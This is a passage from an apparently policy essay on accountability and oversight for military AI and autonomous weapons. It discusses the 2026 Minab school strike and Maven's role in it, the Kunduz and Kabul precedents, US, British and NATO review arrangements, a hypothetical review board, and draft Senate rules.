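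Enforcement is the weak point. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989 over the airliner. The case ended in 1996, more than seven years after the shooting, with a settlement in which Washington agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian dead without admitting legal liability. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven cyber operations that investigators had attributed to states and found an even worse record, with almost no compensation or legal consequences.

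State responsibility also requires a breach. If the brigade commander took every feasible precaution, the state owes the family in the trailer nothing. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof would change this through "war torts", a wartime equivalent of the civil claims people bring after an accident. Crootof's 2016 proposal would make states pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, since there may be nobody to convict. A 2022 version would cover civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful attacks, whether or not they involve an autonomous weapon.

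Nayak and colleagues share Crootof's diagnosis and have drafted treaty language for cyber weapons. Their draft makes a state responsible for harm within the limits of its authorisation, whether or not a human chose the target. But the state could escape responsibility by showing both that the weapon had scored well enough on human control and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. This exception seems to be a mistake, because existing law already makes states answer for soldiers who exceed their orders, and when a machine exceeds its programming, victims have nobody else to turn to.

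War torts would help victims, because a family wouldn't have to prove what anyone was thinking. It is less certain that they would influence commanders, since the money would come from taxpayers and a rich military might treat the payments as a routine expense. States would also have to agree to a forum that could order them to pay, and those that use force most have the least reason to agree.

### The school at Minab

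On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, has recorded at least 157 people killed, including 123 children, none older than 13. In April, a local prosecutor put the total at 156, down from the 168 Iran had reported earlier.

The missiles were almost certainly American. An official said a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). In March, Rona (2026) wrote in *The Iranian School Strike* that the Pentagon had conceded responsibility, but in July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

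Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation from September, and Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN story from July, describe this sequence:

1. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017 it had its own walls and entrances.
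2. In 2019 some US analysts noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database went on listing the site as a military facility.
3. In February 2026 the administration ordered an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets.
4. Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said they did this for "expediency".
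5. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. The rules didn't require it, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one.

NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting staff had used a seven-year-old satellite image that didn't show the school. That doesn't fit well with a commercial image from 2018, which already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Perhaps the staff had a poor image, or nobody looked closely at it.

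### What part AI played

Investigators considered early on whether AI was to blame, according to The New York Times (2026). In the first detailed answer, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that the compound had probably been on a target list that Americans had compiled over decades, and that human analysts missed the school or failed to record it. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare old and new satellite images, and even an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, but his sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for such a check.

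The Bloomberg investigation gives AI a bigger role. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old military label, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials said some personnel at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since reportedly changed the software to look for such inconsistencies.

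Cohen's sources said people saw warnings and overrode them, whereas Bloomberg's said people were waiting for a warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets. Cohen's and Bloomberg's accounts could both be true if the alerts flagged only the age of the intelligence and staff expected Maven to detect that the site had changed. Cohen's account mainly implicates the commanders who overrode the warnings, while Bloomberg's implicates whoever let staff misunderstand what Maven does.

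The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* is right that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. People mislabeled the site and approved the strike. AI probably contributed indirectly, by helping staff prepare more than 1,000 targets for one day and giving some staff false confidence that the data had been checked. The site had been listed as military for years, so the strike might well have happened without Maven.

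Saying that humans were to blame doesn't specify whether the fault lay with thousands of analysts or with the few senior officers who decided to go ahead with old data. Elish's warning applies here even if the software was not at fault.

### Was it a crime?

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission also found US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which "went beyond mere negligence". The White House and State Department rejected the report. The mission can't start criminal cases, but national courts or international tribunals could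 use its findings.

The finding that the state broke the law is better supported than any case against an individual. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That may be enough to establish a breach by the state, but as Rona pointed out in March, not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. According to an article in Lawfare, individuals may be guilty if they acted recklessly enough.

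A case against the commanders would probably depend on how specific the warnings were. A general notice that many files were old would support a charge of carelessness, while an alert that nobody had verified this building for seven years would make recklessness much easier to prove. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

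Command responsibility would also be a difficult charge to bring over the Minab strike, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Nothing published suggests that the crews who fired the missiles knew about the school, so there may have been no such crime. Prosecutors would have to base their case on the commanders' own decisions.

### Who investigated, and what followed

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command but hasn't named the officer. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command then held on to it. An official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed more examination.

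Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, according to Cohen's sources, although commanders still planning strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid the same mistake. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence. One official said the independent investigation replaced this stage and the two could not run together, but a source told Cohen they could have.

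The agency had reason to be careful. A year earlier, its assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted the president's claim that the strikes "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job.

In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon was publicly saying it was still going on. The report did not appear to be public by early December. The Pentagon had announced no punishments.

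### Two earlier strikes without the machine problem

On October 3, 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, and a failed communications system kept them from receiving updates in the air. Their coordinates for the target led to an open field, so they picked a nearby building that seemed to match the description. Just before firing, they sent that building's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched the hospital's.

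In Kabul on August 29, 2021, a drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was planning a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the suspicious containers he loaded probably held water. The strike killed him and nine members of his family. A few days later, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs called it "righteous." The Pentagon admitted the strike was a mistake after New York Times journalists showed who Ahmadi was.

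| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 10, including 7 children | At least 157, including 123 children |
| Time until the US admitted a mistake | 3 days | 19 days | No formal admission after nine months |
| Investigators | Three generals from outside the Afghanistan command | The air force's inspector general | An unnamed general from outside Central Command |
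| Findings | Redacted report after seven months | Main findings after two months, redacted documents later after a lawsuit | Unpublished |
| Punishment | 16 people disciplined, nobody charged | None | None announced |

People, not autonomous weapons, chose the targets in Kunduz and Kabul, and investigators could question everyone involved, but nobody faced a criminal charge. The military said Kunduz wasn't a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The Kabul investigation attributed the strike to confirmation bias and poor communication and found no violation of the law of war, although video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch.

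Criminal law therefore deals badly with mistakes in war, whether a person or a machine makes them. Autonomous weapons will probably make this worse, because more of the mistakes will happen inside software, which investigators can't question as they would a person. But the biggest difference between Kunduz and Minab so far has been whether senior leaders were willing to admit a mistake and publish an account of it.

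### Making sure that someone answers

An accountability system can't guarantee honest leaders, but it can make it harder for them to evade responsibility. Australia's 2025 defence policy includes one such measure, a named accountable officer for each AI system. That addresses the problem in the valley, where a dozen people each played a small part and nobody answered for the whole. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further, proposing that each AI system be registered to identified people or organisations and that software check the system's authority whenever it acts.

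A military could easily evade the rule by naming a major who has no power to withdraw the system and replacing him or her every year. That officer would be what Elish calls a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system he or she had little control over. The officer should be senior enough to withdraw the system over a commander's objections, and should remain answerable after leaving the post for decisions made in it. An accountable officer for Maven would not have been enough at Minab, because the error was in a database. Someone also has to be responsible for each site on the target list and recheck it by a fixed date.

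The next part is a signed record of each approval. The public doesn't know who overrode which warning at Minab. A useful record would list the evidence the officer opened, the age of the newest image, any active warnings, and the reason for overriding each one. Officers could defeat this by approving 200 targets with one signature or pasting in the same reason every time. An auditor from outside the command could quickly find both habits if given access to the records, provided that the software records each approval separately.

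Investigators also need the targeting data as it stood when the decision was made. Databases change, and the record of a site may be corrected within hours of an accident. The system should save a copy of the images, labels, alerts and software version behind every approval. An autonomous munition usually destroys its own memory when it explodes. Engineers can partly make up for this by keeping the exact software and running it again on pictures from other sensors. A command that wants to avoid scrutiny can set a short retention period or classify everything, so a body outside the command should hold a second copy.

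A repository of failures and near misses would help people learn before anyone dies. If the munition in the valley had locked on to the trailer and then lost it behind a tree, probably nobody outside the battalion would have heard about it. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and reporting usually protects them from a penalty if the mistake wasn't deliberate. A draft Senate bill includes a similar repository for the military. Units could evade it by reporting only trivial faults, or by filing reports where no one who needs them will look, as happened with the 2019 note about the school, which was in effect a near-miss report filed in the wrong system.

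Neither the people who investigate a strike nor those who decide when to publish the report should answer to the command that carried it out. At Minab the investigator came from outside Central Command, but the report went back to Central Command. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could avoid that deadline by never declaring the report complete. A deadline that runs from the date of the strike, with a public explanation for any extension, would be harder to avoid.

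Investigating causes separately from deciding punishment would also help. After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually convenes one board that takes confidential testimony to find the causes, and another that writes a public report that can support disciplinary action. If Central Command had done something similar after Minab, it could have shared the lessons with its planners at once without weakening a case against anyone.

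The last part is redress. After Kunduz, the US military paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person wounded. At those rates, payments for the 157 dead and at least 95 wounded at Minab would total about $1.2 million, less than the usual price of one Tomahawk, the type of missile NDTV says hit the school. Families also need an admission and an explanation, which cost nothing. The existing American scheme is easy to evade because payment is optional, and it covers only people whom a local commander judges friendly to the United States, which could exclude almost anyone in Iran. An independent office should decide claims based only on the harm.

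A government can also remove the staff who make such a system work. Talking Points Memo reports that under a 2022 plan the Pentagon assigned about 200 people to reducing civilian harm, and that reports of harm were supposed to lead to an assessment or investigation and then to better training. Congress wrote the programme's central office into law the same year. NDTV reports that fewer than 20 people were left after Hegseth's cuts. A former adviser to the programme told ProPublica that after Minab he kept wondering what might have gone differently.

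## How offices, commands and allies share oversight

Several groups in the American military had information that might have saved the school at Minab. Nobody put it together before the missiles flew.

Overseeing any AI-enabled weapon requires information that different people hold. The engineers know what changed in the last update, the testers know what the trials left out, and the commander knows how troops will use the weapon in practice. Somebody has to get them to share what they know while there is still time to change the decision.

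### What shared oversight needs

The group also needs a lawyer and an ethicist. The ethicist is needed because a lawful, well-tested use can still be a bad idea, and the other members' careers may depend on the weapon. The ethicist's place is the hardest to justify to a busy general, because the lawyer already covers what is forbidden. To offer more than general remarks, the ethicist needs access to the test data.

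All members need the same evidence. If the office that wants the weapon brings a summary of its own tests, the others can only check the summary. The Pentagon offers a toolkit through Tradewind AI that developers, lawyers and end users can work through together, but it is a self-evaluation. A British guide for suppliers, which the law firm Burges Salmon summarises, recommends a "system card" that records a system's risks and surroundings in one place. Members should also see other units' reports of accidents and near misses, which the office that wants the weapon has little reason to collect.

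In 2022 the Pentagon set up a four-star council, at the level of its most senior generals and admirals, to govern AI, and folded more than 20 working groups into it. Gregory Allen of CSIS asked at the time which issues the council would decide and which it would only advise on, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body*. A deputy to the chief digital and AI officer didn't confirm that anyone had settled this. Three years later Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, told a hearing that the Pentagon had plenty of leaders but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

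Someone who loses the argument needs a way to put the objection in front of the person who signs off. American diplomats have had the Dissent Channel since 1971. They can send written objections to the secretary of state's planning staff, who are supposed to reply, and the rules forbid reprisals. The channel rarely changes policy, but it makes it harder for a secretary to claim later that nobody raised the problem.

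Finally, the group needs to meet on fixed dates. Otherwise, officials will skip meetings when they are busiest, which is when the department is adopting a lot of new technology.

### The council that stopped meeting

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council is a forum where officials from across the department are supposed to solve shared problems in building lawful and trustworthy AI. It stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Officials told GAO that they had been busy with other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

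The council matters because the Pentagon divides the job: the chief digital and AI officer writes guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. The guidance rests on six tenets from 2021, which cover governance, troops' trust, the life of a product from purchase to retirement, requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. In 2022 officials turned the tenets into 64 planned efforts and assigned each to an office. If the services and agencies don't meet, they can easily interpret the same guidance differently. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* lists this among the problems that GAO fears would remain unsolved if the council lapsed again.

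GAO chose ten components, picked one use of AI in each and surveyed an official about it. It also looked at the central office's staffing and progress. It found that:

- The council still had no charter setting out its members' duties or how often it must meet.
- Four components had run into problems during the gap that they thought more collaboration could have eased.
- The division that runs the council had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026.
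- 29 of the 64 planned efforts were incomplete as of April 2026.
- Four of the ten officials reported requirements that didn't match the tenets, and three didn't know about monitoring.

Contractors build to the requirements, and testers check against them. If nobody writes monitoring into the requirements for a targeting tool, the contractor has no duty to provide it and the tester has no reason to check for it.

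Ten answers are too few to show how common any of this is. Even if GAO had drawn the ten uses at random from the 378 the Pentagon had counted, three answers of "don't know" would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 7% and 65%. GAO chose the components itself, so the uncertainty is greater than that range implies. An official who doesn't know about monitoring may also work on a project that has it, but officials describing their own projects to an auditor have some reason to make them look good.

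Six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, KJZZ reports. That is somewhat reassuring, because it means those teams had at least looked for risks. The other four teams raise more questions, although some of the projects were at an early stage and may not have started looking.

The audit's best evidence is on whether the council met and how many posts were empty, because these are matters of fact that don't depend on the survey. With three people for 378 uses, the division would have 126 uses per person, against about 38 if it were fully staffed. These figures exaggerate the burden, because the division isn't meant to inspect every use. But it is also supposed to run the council, and a charter requiring quarterly meetings wouldn't provide staff to organise them. The count of unfinished efforts is weaker evidence, because naming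 a lead official and building a test method would each count as one effort.

The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to issue a charter and to address staffing, but had done neither by October 22. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation, which casts doubt on the Pentagon's agreement on staffing.

In 2022 GAO made seven recommendations on AI, including one to define the roles of Pentagon organisations when they collaborate. The Pentagon accepted all seven, according to HS Today's *GAO Tells DOD to Improve AI Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance*. GAO has recorded that the Pentagon carried out at least one, a process for reviewing its AI strategy every year. But in October 2026 GAO was asking Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to define those roles, more than four years after officials had said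 they were working on it.

### One command for autonomous weapons

Hegseth plans to bring scattered responsibility under a single Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth combatant command and led by a four-star officer. "Service-like authorities" would give it some control over careers, money and buying, which the services normally control. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own component of the command.

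The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to help the military adapt faster. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was that a military needs a system built to keep changing, not that one type of drone wins wars, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. He wants operators, engineers and entrepreneurs to revise weapons together, with "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units.

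Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to set up the command, which is planned to start in October 2027. Owen West, who took leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, runs it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has led the development of unmanned systems. Both report directly to Hegseth. A November 30 memo gave them until December 4 to send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics. Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army.

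Congress may not back the new command. The idea has support in the Senate, where the armed services committee's draft defence bill proposed a command under a four-star general in June, three months before Hegseth announced his (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). But the head of the House committee has signalled doubts, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The start-up money is also uncertain. It is supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the bill's passage was in doubt.

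Under the November memo, if Congress doesn't legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That could get the command started on time, but it would skip the debate in which lawmakers might have asked who will check its work.

### When the builder is also the judge

A single command would help with some of the problems GAO found. It could collect accident reports in one place, train operators to one standard and notice when two services had bought drones with the same fault. Congress would also have one officer to question. At present, an autonomous weapon might belong to the army, the navy, Special Operations Command or an innovation office, and it isn't clear how the new command would relate to the services' existing programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*.

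The danger is that the officer whose success depends on fielding drones will also decide whether they are ready. Under the 2023 directive, the command could not approve its own weapons, because senior review belongs to officials outside it. But if it gets the power to sponsor weapons, it could class a drone as semi-autonomous and so exempt from that review, write lenient requirements, or choose the test range before those officials saw anything. West and Strasiser can also go directly to Hegseth, bypassing the under secretaries who would have to sign.

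Congress has dealt with this sort of conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it was too easy on the industry. The US Navy's solution is probably more useful here. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the navy set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE. A programme manager is still responsible for building the submarine and for its cost and schedule, but a separate technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and other staff audit the work. All of them are in the navy and want good submarines. The navy has not lost a submarine certified under the programme.

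SUBSAFE suggests that the people who judge a system can be in the military as long as they are outside the builder's chain of command. But SUBSAFE had an easier task, since seawater doesn't adapt as an adversary does. Congress could let the new command build and buy drones but have others decide whether a weapon is exempt from senior review, what tests it must pass, and when to ground it. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which already prepares cases for senior review, could decide on exemptions.

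Lawmakers should also look at who gives the Pentagon its ideas. Hegseth has announced a second effort, Project Meridian, to identify gaps in military capabilities and propose solutions by January 28, 2027. One of its three leaders is Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes the Altius drones. Someone who sells drones shouldn't also help decide whether they are safe enough, even if he sincerely believes that the military needs more of them and is right.

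### Who signs in Britain

British rules on dependable AI in defence, known as JSP 936, cover far more than Directive 3000.09 does. They apply to every defence project that includes AI, so software like Maven falls under them along with weapons. They even address the problem of checking an AI recommendation. Where AI gives an operator advice, the project should identify alternative sources of information. ("Should" means recommended. The rules use "must" for what is compulsory.)

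Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which determines who approves the use.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A committee for the whole of defence, such as the one that approves investments |
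| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the army, which may delegate further |

This sensibly spares generals from approving low-risk software such as a payroll program. Its weakness is that the rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. For example, designers could rate the loitering munition in the valley severe without safeguards but only moderate with a time limit, a boundary and a rule to break off near civilians. The army could then approve it without asking anyone above. All three safeguards might work as intended and the munition could still attack the family in the trailer, because nobody had taught the software to recognise one. A team that is too confident in its safeguards therefore gets less scrutiny. The ministry gives AI in weapons "special attention", which should catch some of these cases, but it would be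 safer to set the approval level for every weapon by its risk without safeguards.

In Britain, 17 defence organisations, from the army to a state-owned steelmaker, each have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The role, which the Ministry of Defence calls "strategic and facilitative", is narrower than that of Australia's accountable officers. The British officers make sure their organisation has the right processes, and each year they submit a statement for the second permanent under-secretary, with evidence that auditors can check. They don't test or certify systems and aren't responsible for using them in operations, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

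The person who can say no is easier to identify before a system enters service than after. The official or committee that approves a system can refuse it. If a system in use is causing severe harm or behaving outside acceptable bounds, the rules require a halt until someone reviews it "at the appropriate level", but they are less clear about who must order the halt. In the valley, it would have to be someone available at 14:20.

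The rules require organisations to create a culture where people of any rank feel safe raising problems. That is the right aim, but a culture is hard to audit. A corporal's dated, written objection and a named officer's reply are much easier to find a year later. Some organisations have appointed more junior responsible AI officers who report incidents and pass concerns upward, which the ministry considers a model worth copying. The ministry also has an ethics panel, which includes outside critics and met ten times between 2021 and October 2025. The panel reviews policies and real cases, but it only advises.

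The ministry acknowledged that its use of the rules in 2025 was at a "formative stage" and that every organisation was short of qualified people. A 2026 analysis by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including whether the evidence is adequate and how people interact with AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. As in Washington, there is pressure to move quickly. In June the defence secretary and the chief of the defence staff told everyone in defence to "be bold", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). They announced a taskforce whose work includes AI-enabled swarms, and listed a legal and ethical framework among the things still to develop.

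### NATO's review board

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has very little power. Each of NATO's 32 member states nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board turns NATO's six principles for responsible AI into toolkits and standards. People who run AI projects inside NATO's own organisation periodically assess themselves against the principles. Member states can choose whether to use the toolkits, and NATO instructs the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI.

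The board's main product is supposed to be a certification standard. Work began in February 2023, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the completion date. The British rules still described the standard as under development in November 2024. The standard will certify the process a team used to build its AI, so a munition built under a certified process could still fail on farm trailers.

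| Arrangement | Who signs | Who can say no | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senior review | Three top officials, twice | Any of the three, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | Sponsors of certain autonomous weapons |
| US Responsible AI council | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| JSP 936 | An official, committee or minister, depending on the risk | Whoever has to approve | All British defence projects that include AI |
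| NATO's review board | Nobody | Nobody | NATO's own bodies, once the standard exists |

The board has no veto over NATO governments' weapons, but it is a bit unfair to fault it for that, because those governments would never have given it one. A common standard could still save a lot of work if it led allies to describe their tests in the same way.

### What allies can share

When allies fight together, each has to decide whether to trust the others' systems. A British organisation that wants to use foreign AI must satisfy itself that the AI meets British policy and provide a statement of ethical assurance. When Britain shares its own AI with a partner, the responsible officer only "should" check, as far as possible, that the partner's use would be in line with that policy. The weaker rule for sharing is realistic, since Britain has little say over how partners use what it provides.

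Test data is the most valuable thing to share. Allies that buy the same munition can pool their trials, as two services of one country can, and five sets of 300 flights without a wrongful attack would lower the upper bound on its error rate to 0.2%. But allies must share failures too. If one of them hid a wrongful attack, the real bound would be about 0.3%, and the others wouldn't know to ask what went wrong.

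Legal reviews are harder to share and less useful to an ally. An American review can't replace a British one, because Britain has joined treaties that the United States hasn't, such as Additional Protocol I and the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Lawyers also worry that releasing their advice would weaken their position in a lawsuit. Britain could still benefit from seeing which questions the American lawyers asked and what conditions they set.

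Secrecy prevents allies from sharing much other information about these weapons. A report that a munition mistakes trailers for launchers when the sun is low would help every ally, but it would help an enemy even more. Training images can reveal what a country's satellites can see. Manufacturers guard their software, and export laws limit what governments may share. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* describes NATO's intelligence data as fragmented across national systems and selectively shared, and identifies speed, integration and trust as bigger problems than a lack of sensors.

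Allies can get round some of this by sharing how often a weapon failed, against what kind of object and in what surroundings, without releasing the pictures. An ally can also keep a set of test images secret, run others' software on it and send back only the scores. The owner would learn that its software had a problem with trailers, though not exactly why. Britain promised in its June letter to look for chances to hold trials with allies, which would be a good place to start.

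Even the data that allies exchange may be of limited use for checking targets. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO's digital arsenal*, NATO's Link 16 network transmits targets that a radar has already identified, but not the raw echoes. The sender has discarded whatever it couldn't identify. An ally using Link 16 to check a target therefore receives the sender's conclusion without the evidence for it.

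Major General Paul Lynch, a British officer and senior NATO intelligence official, says members now share commercial intelligence through exceptions and workarounds. With AI, he says in Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026), they must also agree on "whose model to use on what training data". He wants one common model for the whole alliance. That would make test results easy to pool, but when the model mistook a bus for a launcher, all 32 countries would make the same mistake and have no other model's results to compare. The European Council on Foreign Relations adds that common standards built on American software would make Europe dependent on it. Using common test methods with several different models seems better, though less convenient.

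Allies also disagree about how much control people must have over these weapons. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policies among Australia's coalition partners: the American standard, the British standard and NATO's own wording. An American commander might accept a weapon searching autonomously for ten minutes when a British officer in the same headquarters could not.

In recent air wars, coalitions handled such disagreements by having each country keep an officer at headquarters, the "red card holder", who could refuse missions for that country's aircraft. This works because a country knows which aircraft are its own, but it works less well for software. A Dutch officer can keep a Dutch jet on the ground but can't remove Dutch radar data once a program has merged it into a target recommendation. Countries that want to keep this veto will have to attach conditions to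 their data before they share it.

### A model board and a disputed munition

The hypothetical board below would sit between a weapon's sponsor and the three officials who sign at senior review. It would meet on the first Tuesday of each month and within five days of an urgent request. Its chair and tester would come from outside the sponsor's chain of command.

| Member | What the member brings | What the member can do |
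|---|---|---|
| Chair | No stake in the weapon | Set the agenda, but not edit anyone's statement |
| Field commander | The military need and the cost of delay | Demand an answer by a fixed date |
| Engineer | What has changed in the software | Answer questions, but not vote |
| Tester | All the trial results, including failures | Put the weapon on hold for 14 days |
| Lawyer | The legal limits on its use | Put the weapon on hold for 14 days |
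| Ethicist | Objections to lawful uses | Require a written reply from the officials |
| Ally's officer | The ally's tests and conditions | Withdraw the ally's data or territory |

The board makes recommendations to the officials, who decide. Any official can lift a hold early, but must sign a written reason. Any board member, including the commander, may attach one page of dissent, which goes to the officials unedited.

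Suppose the army has approval to use the loitering munition's autonomous mode in open desert, and now wants to use it in a farming valley. Its soldiers there are dying because jamming stops all its other drones. Staff estimate that the munition would save about one soldier's life a week.

1. Day 1. The army says its earlier approval covers the valley. The board disagrees, because farmland has far more civilians than desert. It can make this ruling itself, so the sponsor doesn't get to decide whether its own weapon needs review.
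2. Day 3. The army presents 300 desert trials with no wrongful attack. The ally's officer reports 100 flights of the same software over farmland, with two wrongful attacks, both on covered trailers. The ally won't release the pictures.
3. Day 4. The army points out that two errors in 400 flights is only 0.5%. The tester replies that the ally's munitions passed just 20 covered trailers, so the rate for trailers is 10%, and could plausibly be as low as 1% or as high as 32%. The tester puts the autonomous mode on hold.
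4. Day 5. The board recommends letting troops use the munition in the valley while an operator approves every target. If the link fails, the munition must disarm. The commander dissents, because jamming is the reason for wanting the weapon. The officials accept the recommendation and attach the dissent.
5. Days 6 to 17. Engineers spend two days retraining the software to break off from anything towed. Testers then fly it past 30 covered trailers a day for ten days. It wrongly attacks one of the 300.
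6. Day 18. The best estimate is now one error in 300, though the rate could be as high as 1.6%. Staff expect munitions searching alone to pass 50 trailers a week. That means a wrongful attack about every six weeks, or nearly one a week if the true rate is at the upper end.

The members now agree on the numbers, but the commander and the ethicist still disagree about what to do. The commander would accept the risk to save a soldier a week. The ethicist answers that a trailer may hold a whole family, and that farmers didn't choose to be in a war.

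The lawyer suggests using the autonomous mode only at night, when staff expect five trailers a week instead of 50. The best estimate is then about one wrongful attack a year. The commander likes this idea, but the tester points out that all 300 passes took place in daylight and asks for ten more days to repeat them in the dark. The ethicist worries that people driving through a battlefield at night with everything they own under a tarpaulin are probably fleeing.

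The board recommends the night trials, and the commander writes a second dissent, estimating that one or two soldiers will die because of the wait. If the three officials decide to wait, they must answer the commander's page. If they lift the hold instead, they must give a signed reason and answer the ethicist's page.

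## Limits set by legislatures, suppliers and treaties

The three officials at senior review, who could overrule anyone on the invented board with a signed page, couldn't overrule an act of Congress, a supplier that won't sell, or a treaty their country has joined. People tried to limit American weapons in all three ways during 2026, and by early December no attempt had clearly succeeded.

### The Senate's draft rules

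Each year Congress passes a defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft for fiscal 2027 by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The draft's rules on autonomous weapons and AI come mostly from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted these rules.

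The draft isn't hostile to the technology, and even urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. In return, the systems it covers would have to:

1. allow appropriate levels of human judgment, and leave commanders and operators with ultimate responsibility for the use of force;
2. let operators supervise them, and intervene in an attack or end it;
3. have fail-safes that allow manual control;
4. give operators enough data to monitor them;
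5. keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets.

The draft would also put senior review into law, set criteria for testing and create the repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS. That would give members of Congress some of the information the public lost access to when the test office took down its reports.

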